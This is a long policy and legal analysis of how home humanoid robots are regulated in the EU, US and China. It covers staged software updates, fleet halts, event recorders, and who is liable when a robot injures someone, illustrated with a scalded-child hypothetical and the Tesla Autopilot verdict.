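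It isn't certain that the Machinery Regulation covers a home humanoid. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A laundry-folding robot with Wi-Fi fits that description fairly well. Osborne Clarke nevertheless treats autonomous consumer robots as machinery. That is probably the better reading, since the low-voltage rules mainly address electrical hazards and a walking robot poses many others. A maker would still be wise to ask the authorities before relying on either reading.

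If the regulation does apply, some of its safety requirements are awkward for a humanoid. A machine has to cut the power to its motors after a normal stop, which would make a standing robot fall. But the regulation also permits a stop that keeps the power on, provided the machine monitors the stop, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. A robot that crouches before switching off can therefore probably comply. The machine also must not drop what it is holding if the power or network fails.

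The most difficult requirement applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The maker can define the space as the owner's home, but the task is much harder to define when the robot's main selling point is that it can attempt almost anything. The obvious solution would be a list of permitted chores, though this would make the robot less general than advertised. The regulation accepts that current technology can't always meet its objectives, in which case the maker must come as close as possible.

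### When an outside body has to examine the robot

Makers assess most machines themselves. Article 25 of the European Union's regulation lets them do this for any machine outside the categories in Annex I, which has no category for humanoids. If a system with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to carry out a safety function, an independent assessor, known as a notified body, must assess that system but need not assess the rest of the robot.

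If a robot has a learned controller for every movement and a conventional, safety-rated limiter on speed and force, its maker can probably approve it without outside help, even though nobody can fully predict what the controller will do. If the maker adds a learned model that detects people and triggers a stop, as in Agility Robotics' Digit 5, it probably needs a notified body, although the addition may well make the robot safer. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to leave learned detection out, or to describe it as a convenience feature.

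That description might not succeed, because the regulation defines a safety function broadly, as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A planner that keeps a robot from handing a toddler a knife plausibly meets this definition. If so, much of the semantic safety software in a home humanoid would need outside assessment.

Lawyers and engineers also disagree about what "self-evolving" means. Most robots' neural networks learn before sale and then stay fixed until the next update. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (Intertek, 2025) notes that the regulation does not define the term technically, so it is unclear whether these networks count, and concludes that they may if they adapt their behavior during operation. The regulation's preamble supports both readings. It exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", which could describe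 a fixed network, but adds that such software only executes certain automated functions, which describes a VLA poorly. It calls for outside assessment because self-evolving systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to networks. All of this is also true of a fixed neural network, so Intertek's broad reading seems closer to the rule's purpose.

A maker that needs a notified body has three options. The body can examine one specimen of the design and leave the maker to ensure that the rest match it, approve the maker's whole quality system, or check every robot individually. Approval of the quality system is probably the most practical for a company that changes its software every month, because the body then examines how the company tests updates as well as one particular version.

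Official guidance is still incomplete. Minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that a group, with a subgroup on AI, was still drafting a non-binding guide to the regulation. CMS adds that the EU hasn't yet listed the 2025 industrial robot standards as harmonised standards, so a maker that follows them gets no legal presumption that its robot complies.

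### How the AI Act now connects to machinery

Under the original AI Act, a machine with a learned safety function could be subject to all of the Act's high-risk rules as well as the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, ended most of this overlap. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

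Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to removing machinery from the AI Act's direct rules, because AI now does safety-critical work that mechanical guards or human judgement used to do. The legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* replies, in effect, that lawmakers have moved the protection rather than dropped it. The objection is strongest for the 18 months after January 2027, when humanoids can enter the EU market under the new machinery rules without the AI requirements. After that, its strength depends on how much of the AI Act the Commission carries over into the machinery rules. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, described the Machinery Regulation as a necessary update for robots with AI, so even during those 18 months the regulation will be stricter than the directive it replaces.

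The July law also narrowed what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The maker determines the system's intended purpose, and functions meant only for automation or convenience don't qualify. But AI whose malfunction endangers people can still be a safety component, which could include a controller that moves a frying pan. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe the Commission's draft guidelines from May, which cover when AI in machines and robots is high-risk. CMS expected the final version by the end of 2026.

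If a home humanoid turns out to be an excluded household appliance, it would be classed as radio equipment, which is still on the list of products that the AI Act can regulate directly. The Act's high-risk rules could therefore apply to a robot in a kitchen but not to the same robot in a factory.

### The United States

No American agency approves a home humanoid before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees products that people buy or rent for their homes, and the law requires it to rely on voluntary standards where these work well enough. A maker can test its robot against the service-robot standard UL 3300, but generally doesn't have to. If the maker learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the commission within 24 hours.

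Peloton's Tread+ treadmill shows how US regulators handle a dangerous connected machine in the home. In April 2021 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) warned families with small children to stop using it, after reports that it had pulled people, pets and objects underneath and that one child had died. Peloton at first rejected the warning, then recalled about 125,000 treadmills in May. It later paid a $19 million penalty, partly for reporting the hazard too late. The CPSC relies on companies to agree to most recalls, because forcing one requires a legal proceeding that can take years.

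Workplaces come under a different agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates employers rather than robot makers. OSHA has no specific standard for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. Employers must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24. These duties apply to a cleaning company that sends its staff into a home with a humanoid, but not to a family that employs its own cleaner, because OSHA exempts private households that hire people for domestic work.

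The best-known humanoid bill of 2026, the American Security Robotics Act, deals with national security and would not address physical dangers such as a robot falling on its owner. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced it in March to keep federal agencies from buying or using ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other countries that the United States treats as adversaries.

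### China

China makes most of the world's humanoids, so its rules influence what other countries import. In February 2026, a technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Its six parts range from components and computing to complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. A standard system is mostly a plan for which standards to write. Many Chinese standards are recommendations that a maker must follow only if another rule or a contract requires it.

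The standard system does not license the sale of humanoids. A maker may still have to register part of its product, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many public-facing services to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator. That review mainly covers the content the AI produces, so it provides little protection against physical accidents, such as a robot dropping a kettle.

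China is stricter about software updates for cars. Since early 2025, makers of connected cars have had to file updates with the authorities before releasing them, and updates that change important safety features require more scrutiny. The same ministry helped write those rules, so it could introduce a similar requirement for humanoids without inventing a new procedure.

### An update changes the robot after approval

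An assessor examines one version of the software. Suppose a robot passes in March, and in June the maker sends out an update that lets it put away groceries. The robot now handles bleach, glass jars and brightly coloured dishwasher tablets. If it puts the tablets in a bowl of sweets, a child could eat one. The assessor didn't test for that in March because the robot couldn't put groceries away then.

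The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change the maker did not foresee or plan. A maker that promises new abilities with every update, as 1X does for NEO, has arguably planned them all. The change must also create or increase a risk that calls for new guards, a modified safety system, or extra measures for stability or strength, and an update that adds an ability such as grocery sorting might need none of these.

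The regulation does require the original risk assessment to cover updates the maker foresees. The maker can properly assess a specific plan, such as faster walking next year, but not a skill that nobody has yet decided to build. A strict authority could reply that a maker who can't describe an update hasn't foreseen it, which would close much of the loophole. New robots leaving the factory with the June software must comply in any case, so the loophole mostly concerns robots already in people's homes.

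When developers retrain a VLA to handle groceries, they change parameters that the robot also uses for frying, so its frying can get worse as its grocery handling improves. Conventional software mostly avoids this problem because a programmer can add a grocery function without changing the frying function. After retraining a VLA, the maker has to test everything again, including chores the update was never meant to affect.

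### One fault in 20,000 robots

Suppose the June update causes the dishwasher-tablet error once in every 100,000 hours of operation. A single robot that worked 20 hours a day would make the error about once in 14 years. In a fleet of 20,000 such robots, the expected number is

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 20}{100{,}000} = 4 \text{ errors a day}$$

Home robots will probably work fewer hours. At three hours a day, the fleet would still produce about four errors a week.

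A software fault arrives in every robot at once, whereas mechanical faults build up gradually across a fleet as parts wear, and they differ from robot to robot. A shared trigger can also make the robots fail at the same moment. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights. Many Waymo cars stopped in the street, although none had broken down, because they requested confirmation from remote staff faster than the staff could answer.

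Bad updates can spread fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, including some at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike began releasing that type of file in stages only after this incident.

### Limits, tests and staged release

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a few robots first and waits before sending it to more. The table shows what each stage would reveal about the tablet fault if each stage lasted a week and the robots worked 20 hours a day. The chance of at least one error is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of errors.

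| Robots with the update | Robot-hours in a week | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (1%) | 28,000 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 2,000 (10%) | 280,000 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 20,000 (all) | 2,800,000 | 28 | nearly 100% |

The small stage would probably miss this fault, but it would easily catch one that occurs every 1,000 hours. The 10% stage would probably reveal the tablet fault after about three errors instead of 28. But someone has to notice the errors and connect them with the update, and a parent who finds a tablet in the sweet bowl may blame another family member. The robots updated first also need to be in varied homes. If they all belong to childless volunteers, a week without an injury is little evidence that the update is safe in homes with children.

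Before any release, the maker can run *regression tests*, which check whether the new version still does everything the old one did. If the old version makes a dangerous error in one task out of 10,000 and the new one in two, the maker needs about 185,000 simulated tasks with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Figure already uses simulation on this scale to train its balance network, so running this many tests is practical. But simulation can't reveal a fault involving dishwasher tablets if the simulated kitchen has none. Makers should add each real accident to the tests so that later versions don't repeat it.

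*Rollback* returns the robots to the previous software version. UN Regulation 156, which many countries apply to cars, offers a precedent. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the old version or go into a safe state. The manufacturer must also check whether an update affects the car's approval and, if it does, go back to the authority. A robot should update only when it is on its charger with empty hands. Rollback may reopen security holes that the update closed.

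Regulators could also set limits on what a maker may change without a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices with AI. The maker submits a plan that describes the intended changes and how it will test them, and if the agency approves the plan with the device, changes within the plan need no further application. A scheme for home humanoids could look like this:

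| Type of update | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Security repair | Closing a hole in the login system | Maker's tests, then fast release |
| Better performance at a permitted chore | Folding towels more neatly | Regression tests and staged release |
| New chore without a new type of hazard | Dusting shelves | The same, plus a revised risk assessment |
| New type of hazard | Frying, or handling medicines | Outside assessment |
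| Change to a safety function | A new model for detecting people | Outside assessment |

Makers would sometimes misclassify a task's risk, because even putting away groceries can involve handling bleach. Ordinary code outside the neural network could enforce the limits by blocking certain instructions until the maker has permission, but it couldn't stop the robot from picking up a knife by mistake while clearing the table.

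The main objection to requiring outside assessments is their cost. If an assessment cost €50,000 and a maker needed one every month, the maker would pay €600,000 a year. That is €30 per robot for a fleet of 20,000, but €3,000 for a fleet of 200, so monthly assessments would favor the largest makers. A plan approved in advance would reduce this cost, as would a rule that makers group hazardous new skills into one or two updates a year.

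### Attackers and the update system

An attacker who takes over a humanoid can use its cameras, microphones and arms. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within wireless range could take complete control of a robot, which could then spread the attack to others nearby without further action by the attacker.

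The maker's update system is an even more attractive target because it can reach the whole fleet. Robots should accept only software with the maker's digital signature, and no employee should be able to sign and release an update alone. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software against deliberate corruption, though it doesn't prescribe these methods. The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any change to that software.

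The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) from CECIMO, a European machine-tool association, asked the European Commission to postpone these requirements. It argued that they were unclear, that the standards would arrive too late, and that makers might have to do the compliance work twice because the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full only in December 2027. The Commission answered in April that it foresaw no delay. It was aiming to have the main standard published in October 2026, about three months before the requirements apply. The complaint about timing is therefore fair, particularly for small firms, although a known attack on a commercial humanoid makes a long delay hard to defend.

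The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to fix security holes throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and to deliver these fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible. Keeping them separate is especially useful for humanoids because a new skill needs weeks of staged release, while attackers may exploit a hole within hours. If one update contained both the skill and the fix, the maker would have to rush the skill or delay the fix.

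### Event recorders and incident reports

After an accident, investigators need to know which software the robot was running, what it sensed and what it commanded. New cars in the EU carry event data recorders, which store speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires machines with self-evolving behaviour, including robots, to allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Both records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so they don't automatically help an injured person.

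A robot with 60 joints that records three numbers per joint 200 times a second produces about 9 megabytes a minute, and several compressed video streams might add 120 megabytes. A maker could therefore store the last minute before every fall, hard contact or emergency stop for almost nothing. The tablet error would involve none of these events, so the recorder would also need a button or voice command that saves the last hour when the owner notices something wrong.

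An hour of video from inside a home reveals much more than a car's speed does. EU rules require car recorders to keep anonymised data in a closed system, and a robot could follow the same principle by storing joint movements routinely and video only around an incident. Encrypting the video on the robot, so that opening it required the owner's consent or a court order, would address most of the privacy objection. But it would also slow an investigation while other robots might be making the same error.

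Incident reports let an authority see patterns that no single household can. American rules for automated cars require companies to report serious crashes within days. The AI Act's rule, which the Commission must reflect in machinery law by August 2028, generally allows 15 days, in which a fleet that makes four errors a day would make 60. Reports should therefore include near misses, such as a pill that a parent found in time. They should also state how many hours the fleet has worked, because ten reports could mean that a robot is dangerous or only that it is widely used.

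Europe's existing accident data are poorly suited to detecting unsafe home humanoids, and one model could injure dozens of people before the statistics showed anything unusual. The Commission's machinery study relied mainly on workplace accidents because the data in a wider injury database had an incompatible structure. Stakeholders also asked for the study to establish whether the machine was at fault.

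### Who may halt a fleet?

A recall normally means that owners return the product or get it repaired, but the manufacturer can repair a connected machine with another software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States and sent them software that changed the warnings in their driver-assistance system. Such a repair takes time to write and test, and robots may have to stop working in the meantime.

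Robotaxis offer a precedent. In October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding part of the crash video. Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country and changed the software in 950 of them.

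California could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate. The EU also requires type approval for fully automated vehicles, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A home humanoid has no operating permit for an authority to suspend. The Machinery Regulation defines a recall as a measure to get a product back from its user, and none of its definitions describes a remote halt. The authorities may also lack staff, since the Commission has described them as under-resourced. A new rule could require every maker to have a tested way to halt its fleet and let a named authority order its use within hours. A court could review the order soon afterwards.

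The halt itself can hurt people, as Cruise's attempt to pull over did. In a fleet of 20,000 robots that work 20 hours a day, about 16,700 are working at any moment. If one in 200 of those is holding hot oil, a blade or part of a person's weight, an instant freeze would catch about 83 robots in a dangerous position. The tablet fault would take three weeks to cause as many errors. A fleet halt should therefore have several levels:

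- block the faulty skill and leave the others working
- accept no new tasks, but finish the current one
- put down any load, move away from people and sit
- stop moving at once, for example when an attacker has taken control

Blocking the skill would be enough for the dishwasher tablets. It would also do the least harm to an owner who can't get out of bed and depends on the robot for water.

Remote stops can also be misused. In 2022, someone remotely disabled farm machinery that Russian troops had taken from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Few people objected, but the same ability would let a maker switch off the robot of a customer who had missed a payment, or a government switch off its critics' robots. A criminal who obtained it could demand a ransom for 20,000 robots. The stop channel should therefore be unable to command any other movement, require approval from two people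 in separate organisations, and tell the owner who ordered the halt and why. Getting two approvals would take some minutes, which matters during an attack but very little for a fault that occurs four times a day.

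## Who is liable when a home robot causes harm

A regulator can prevent further injuries by halting a fleet of robots, but anyone already hurt usually has to claim compensation under liability law, which determines who pays and what the claimant must prove. Courts have had little chance to apply this law to home humanoids, so lawyers have to reason from cases about cars, appliances and software.

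### One scald, five possible defendants

Suppose a family has a humanoid robot that makes tea. Overnight the maker sends an update that changes how the robot holds a kettle. The next afternoon a friend visits with his four-year-old daughter. The robot can't get the kettle off its base and asks for help. A remote operator takes over, lifts the kettle and returns control while the robot is still holding the kettle. Two seconds later the robot turns toward the table, the kettle tips, and boiling water burns the girl's arm and chest.

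The update may have weakened the robot's grip, or the operator may have chosen a bad moment to hand over. The AI model may have failed to detect the child. The owner may have ignored a warning to keep children out of the kitchen. The girl's parents can sue on her behalf, and they would be wise to sue all the potential defendants together, because each will blame the others.

| Defendant | What the girl must prove | Likely defence |
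|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The robot was defective and the defect caused the burn, or the maker was careless | The operator or the owner caused it |
| Supplier of the AI model | The model was defective; in the United States, often also that it counts as a product | The robot maker used the model for something it wasn't meant for |
| Operator's employer | The operator was careless, or the employer was careless about training or staffing | The robot was back in control when the kettle tipped |
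| Owner | The owner was careless | Nobody could expect an owner to foresee the fault |
| Rental firm, if the family rents | The firm was careless; in many American states, only that the robot was defective | The firm just passed on the maker's product |

### Carelessness by the operator, the owner or the rental firm

Claims against those who didn't make the robot mostly depend on *negligence*, also called fault liability. The girl must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the second step as an inequality. A defendant falls short by leaving out a precaution when

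$$B < PL$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of that harm. The operator could have spent ten more seconds putting the kettle down before handing over. At $30 an hour, ten seconds cost about 8 cents. If the early handover added a one-in-a-million chance of a burn that costs $300,000, the expected harm was 30 cents, so the operator should have waited.

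Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, so it doesn't matter whether the operator could afford to. The employer may also be at fault itself, for instance if it gave each operator so many robots that hurried handovers became normal. Its best defence is that only two seconds passed between the handover and the spill, so the robot's log of who was in control is crucial evidence. 1X employs its remote operators directly, so it would gain little by blaming the operator instead of the robot. If a maker hires operators through a contractor abroad, the girl may face two companies that blame each other, one of them outside her local court's reach.

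Carelessness by the owner is harder to show, because the robot is meant to make tea and the owner may not have known about the update. The claim would be much stronger if the robot's app had displayed a warning against letting children into the kitchen and the owner had dismissed it. In France, the owner might be liable even without carelessness, because a person who has custody of a thing is liable for the harm it causes. French courts have sometimes split custody between the user, who controls how a thing is used, and the maker, who controls its internal structure. A robot that its maker can update and steer remotely seems a good candidate for such a split.

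A rental firm must take reasonable care in choosing which robots to send to which homes. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) warn that the company's four-legged robot is not meant for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation provides. A firm that sent a robot with such a warning to a family with toddlers would struggle to defend itself.

### Three kinds of defect

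*Strict product liability* doesn't depend on how careful the maker was. A maker that tested its robot thoroughly still has to pay if the robot was defective and the defect caused the injury. American law distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A *manufacturing defect* makes one robot differ from its own design, such as a badly fitted wrist bearing that lets the kettle tip.
- A *design defect* is in every robot of that model, such as software that lets it carry boiling water past a child.
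- A *warning defect* is missing or inadequate information about a danger, such as an update that changes how the robot carries liquids.

An error in a learned policy doesn't fit neatly into this list. Courts would probably treat it as a design defect, since every robot in the fleet runs an identical copy of the network. But a lawyer could argue that the behavior departs from the design, because the maker never intended any robot to tip a kettle over a guest.

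Courts commonly use two tests for design defects. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation and its allies filed in support of the carmaker Tesla, describes both as Florida courts apply them. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test favors the girl, though the maker could reply that nobody has settled expectations of such a new machine. Under the risk-utility test, she must show that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the risk and that the robot was not reasonably safe without it.

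### What would a better neural network have looked like?

An expert witness can show a jury that a stepladder with a wider base would have stayed upright, but no expert can point to the parameters in a vision-language-action (VLA) model that the maker should have set differently. The expert also can't promise that a different network would have been safer overall, because retraining can make other skills worse.

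In this case the previous version of the software is an obvious alternative, because it existed, cost nothing extra and was running the day before. But the girl would still have to show that it would have prevented her burn. If the old version spills at a rate $r_0$ and the new one at a higher rate $r_1$, the chance that the update was responsible for any particular spill is roughly

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

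If the old version spills in 2 of every 100,000 pours and the new one in 5, the chance that the update caused a given spill is 60%, which meets the usual standard of "more likely than not". If the new version spills in only 3, the chance is 33% and the argument fails. A maker whose update raised the risk by half could therefore win every case argued on these statistics alone, although a third of the spills would not have happened without the update. Simulating the seconds before the spill with both versions might give better evidence, if the robot recorded enough data.

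The girl's lawyers would probably do better to propose a design change outside the network, such as a rule that stops the robot from carrying boiling water when a person is within 2 metres, or a kettle with a locking lid. Either would have helped no matter which version of the network was running, and an engineer can build both and test them in front of a jury.

Software updates also make it harder to decide which date matters. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the state of the art at the time of manufacture, but a robot's software may be much newer than its hardware.

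### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and resolves several of these problems in the girl's favor. It covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text gave a start date one day later, which the EU corrected in May.

The EU Product Liability Directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished and another twelve countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, as having drafts. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) named the same three as finished as of August 2026, and other parliaments may have acted since. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a private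 company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The girl can therefore claim her whole loss from either the robot maker or the supplier of a defective model, and leave them to divide it. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions. Google DeepMind might argue this if a robot maker used its planner to carry kettles, because the planner's model card forbids safety-critical uses. If the robot maker is outside the EU, as most humanoid makers are, she can also sue the importer.

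Under the 1985 rules, a maker could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So if last night's update caused the spill, the maker is liable even though the robot was harmless when sold. The maker of a robot sold on 1 December 2026 could still use the old defence, unless the update changed the robot so much that the law treats it as a new product.

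It isn't clear whether courts will treat remote operation as part of the robot. The directive doesn't cover services in general, but it treats a digital service as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A robot that needs an operator for unfamiliar chores arguably fits that description, though the maker would reply that a person's bad judgement is not a digital service.

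### Proof when nobody can explain the network

The directive also makes it easier for the girl to prove her case, in stages:

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and the test results for the update.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also does so if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
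3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the burn, is likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. In the preamble, the European Union gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, and a robot that pours boiling water over a guest seems fairly similar. A missing log counts against the maker if the law required one. The injured person doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

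Businesses worry about how courts will use these powers. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The request is reasonable because courts in different countries could interpret "likely" and "excessive difficulties" differently.

A maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the maker controlled the robot. This defence looks weak in the kettle case, because anyone who simulated enough pours would have found the fault, and a maker that can send updates keeps control long after the sale. On a plain reading of the directive, the father's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the maker owes the girl, though the maker could seek a contribution from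 him under national law.

The directive helps her much less against the operator's employer, the owner or a rental firm if they were merely careless. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with those claims, but the Commission, which proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The Council of the European Union (2024) described it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered these defendants to hand over evidence about high-risk AI and, in some circumstances, presumed that their carelessness led to what the AI did. Without it, she depends on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

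### American law and the small print

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Courts usually treat software inside a physical machine as part of the machine, so the robot maker can't avoid liability by blaming the code. The supplier of a model that runs in the cloud has a better argument against liability, because many courts have regarded software on its own as a service or as information. That view may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, insofar as they concerned the app's design.

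A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

Contracts matter more for the owner than for a guest. 1X's pre-order terms limit the company's total liability to the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows. They provide for California law and courts. They have no arbitration clause, which would send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, though the later terms of sale might add one. The rental agreement for Moxie, a small companion robot for children, requires arbitration and bans class actions.

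The visiting girl didn't sign these terms, so they generally don't bind her. If the kettle had burned the owner instead, the owner might have had to go to arbitration. Arbitration hearings are usually private, so other owners may never learn of the fault. The $200 limit would probably fail even against the owner, because American commercial law presumes that such limits are unfair when a consumer product injures someone. The EU directive bans them for the injuries it covers.

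### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

The closest decided case concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

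In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

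The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's car lacked three features: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The first two are restrictions around the driving software, much like a rule against a home robot carrying boiling water near people. The plaintiffs didn't try to show how Tesla should have trained the software itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that such safety features weren't standard in 2019, and that more automatic braking could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. It calls heavy liability for obvious human error an "innovation tax", because a maker that adds one safety feature might have to pay for leaving out others.

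Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. This limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

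Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, and a company can behave badly even if somebody else caused most of the harm. This weakens the argument in the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award makes no sense when the driver was mainly at fault. It also means that internal warnings like those Figure's former head of product safety describes in his lawsuit could be expensive for a robot maker.

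The girl's case against the robot maker looks stronger than the case against Tesla, because McGee was in the driver's seat with his foot on the accelerator, while the robot's owner only asked for tea. The operator is more like McGee, but only until the handover. Suppose a jury sets the girl's loss at $900,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the maker, 40% to the operator's employer and 10% to the owner. In Florida each defendant pays only its own share, so if the employer is bankrupt she gets $540,000. Under the EU directive the maker would owe her the full $900,000 and would have to seek the others' shares from them.

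One verdict is weak evidence of how juries will treat robots, and there may not be many more soon. Tesla settled another fatal Autopilot case before trial in September (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The Florida trial also showed how important access to data is. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

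### What insurance would pay

A typical American home policy covers the owner's liability if a guest is injured, often with a limit between $100,000 and $500,000. It also pays a few thousand dollars of a guest's medical bills regardless of fault. It normally doesn't cover injuries to members of the household, so the visiting girl would be better protected than the owner's daughter.

Exclusions in insurance policies may cause disputes. Many home policies exclude motor vehicles but make exceptions for machines that service the home, such as ride-on mowers, and an insurer could argue about which of these a walking robot resembles. Home policies also limit cover for business activities, which matters if the owner runs a daycare centre at home. For company policies, the insurance data firm Verisk has offered a standard exclusion for generative AI since January 2026. It is unclear whether this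 exclusion applies to a VLA, which generates movements rather than text, and the answer could be worth millions of dollars to a robot maker.

To price the risk, an insurer needs to know how often robots injure people and how much each injury costs. If a robot works $h$ hours a year, causes serious injuries at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and each costs $S$, the expected cost per year is

$$h \lambda S$$

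If a home robot runs for 1,000 hours a year and each serious injury costs $300,000, the expected injury cost per robot is $30 a year at one serious injury per 10 million hours, and $300 a year at one per million. Ruling out even the higher rate would take about 3 million hours of use without a serious injury, so insurers can't yet tell which figure is more accurate.

Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly independent. At the lower rate, a fleet of 20,000 robots would cause about two serious injuries a year. A bad update that burned one person a day for three weeks would cause 21, more than ten years' worth. Insurers therefore need the maker's records of operating hours, injuries and near misses for each software version, and they need to know how quickly the maker can withdraw an update. An owner can supply almost none of this, which is a good reason for the maker to buy the insurance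 for its whole fleet.

### Who should pay?

Strict liability for makers could expand to cover any injury that a robot's movements cause, whether or not the robot was defective. The maker designs the software, chooses when to update it and can halt the fleet, so it can prevent more accidents than anyone else. The girl wouldn't need to argue about alternative designs. The best objection is that careful makers would also pay for injuries that reckless owners cause, and some makers might leave the market. The "innovation tax" argument is weaker here than in the Tesla case, because a maker can only gain by adding a feature that prevents injuries if it would owe compensation with or without that feature. At $300 a year, the cost would be about 5% of what NEO's subscribers pay.

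Others would put liability on the operator, whoever decides where and when the robot works, because the owner knows if the home has a toddler or a cluttered floor and the maker may not. But a family can't inspect a neural network and may not be able to pay compensation for a serious burn. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, up to €2 million for death or injury. The proposal included "backend" operators who keep control of the technology from a distance, so it would have covered many robot makers too.

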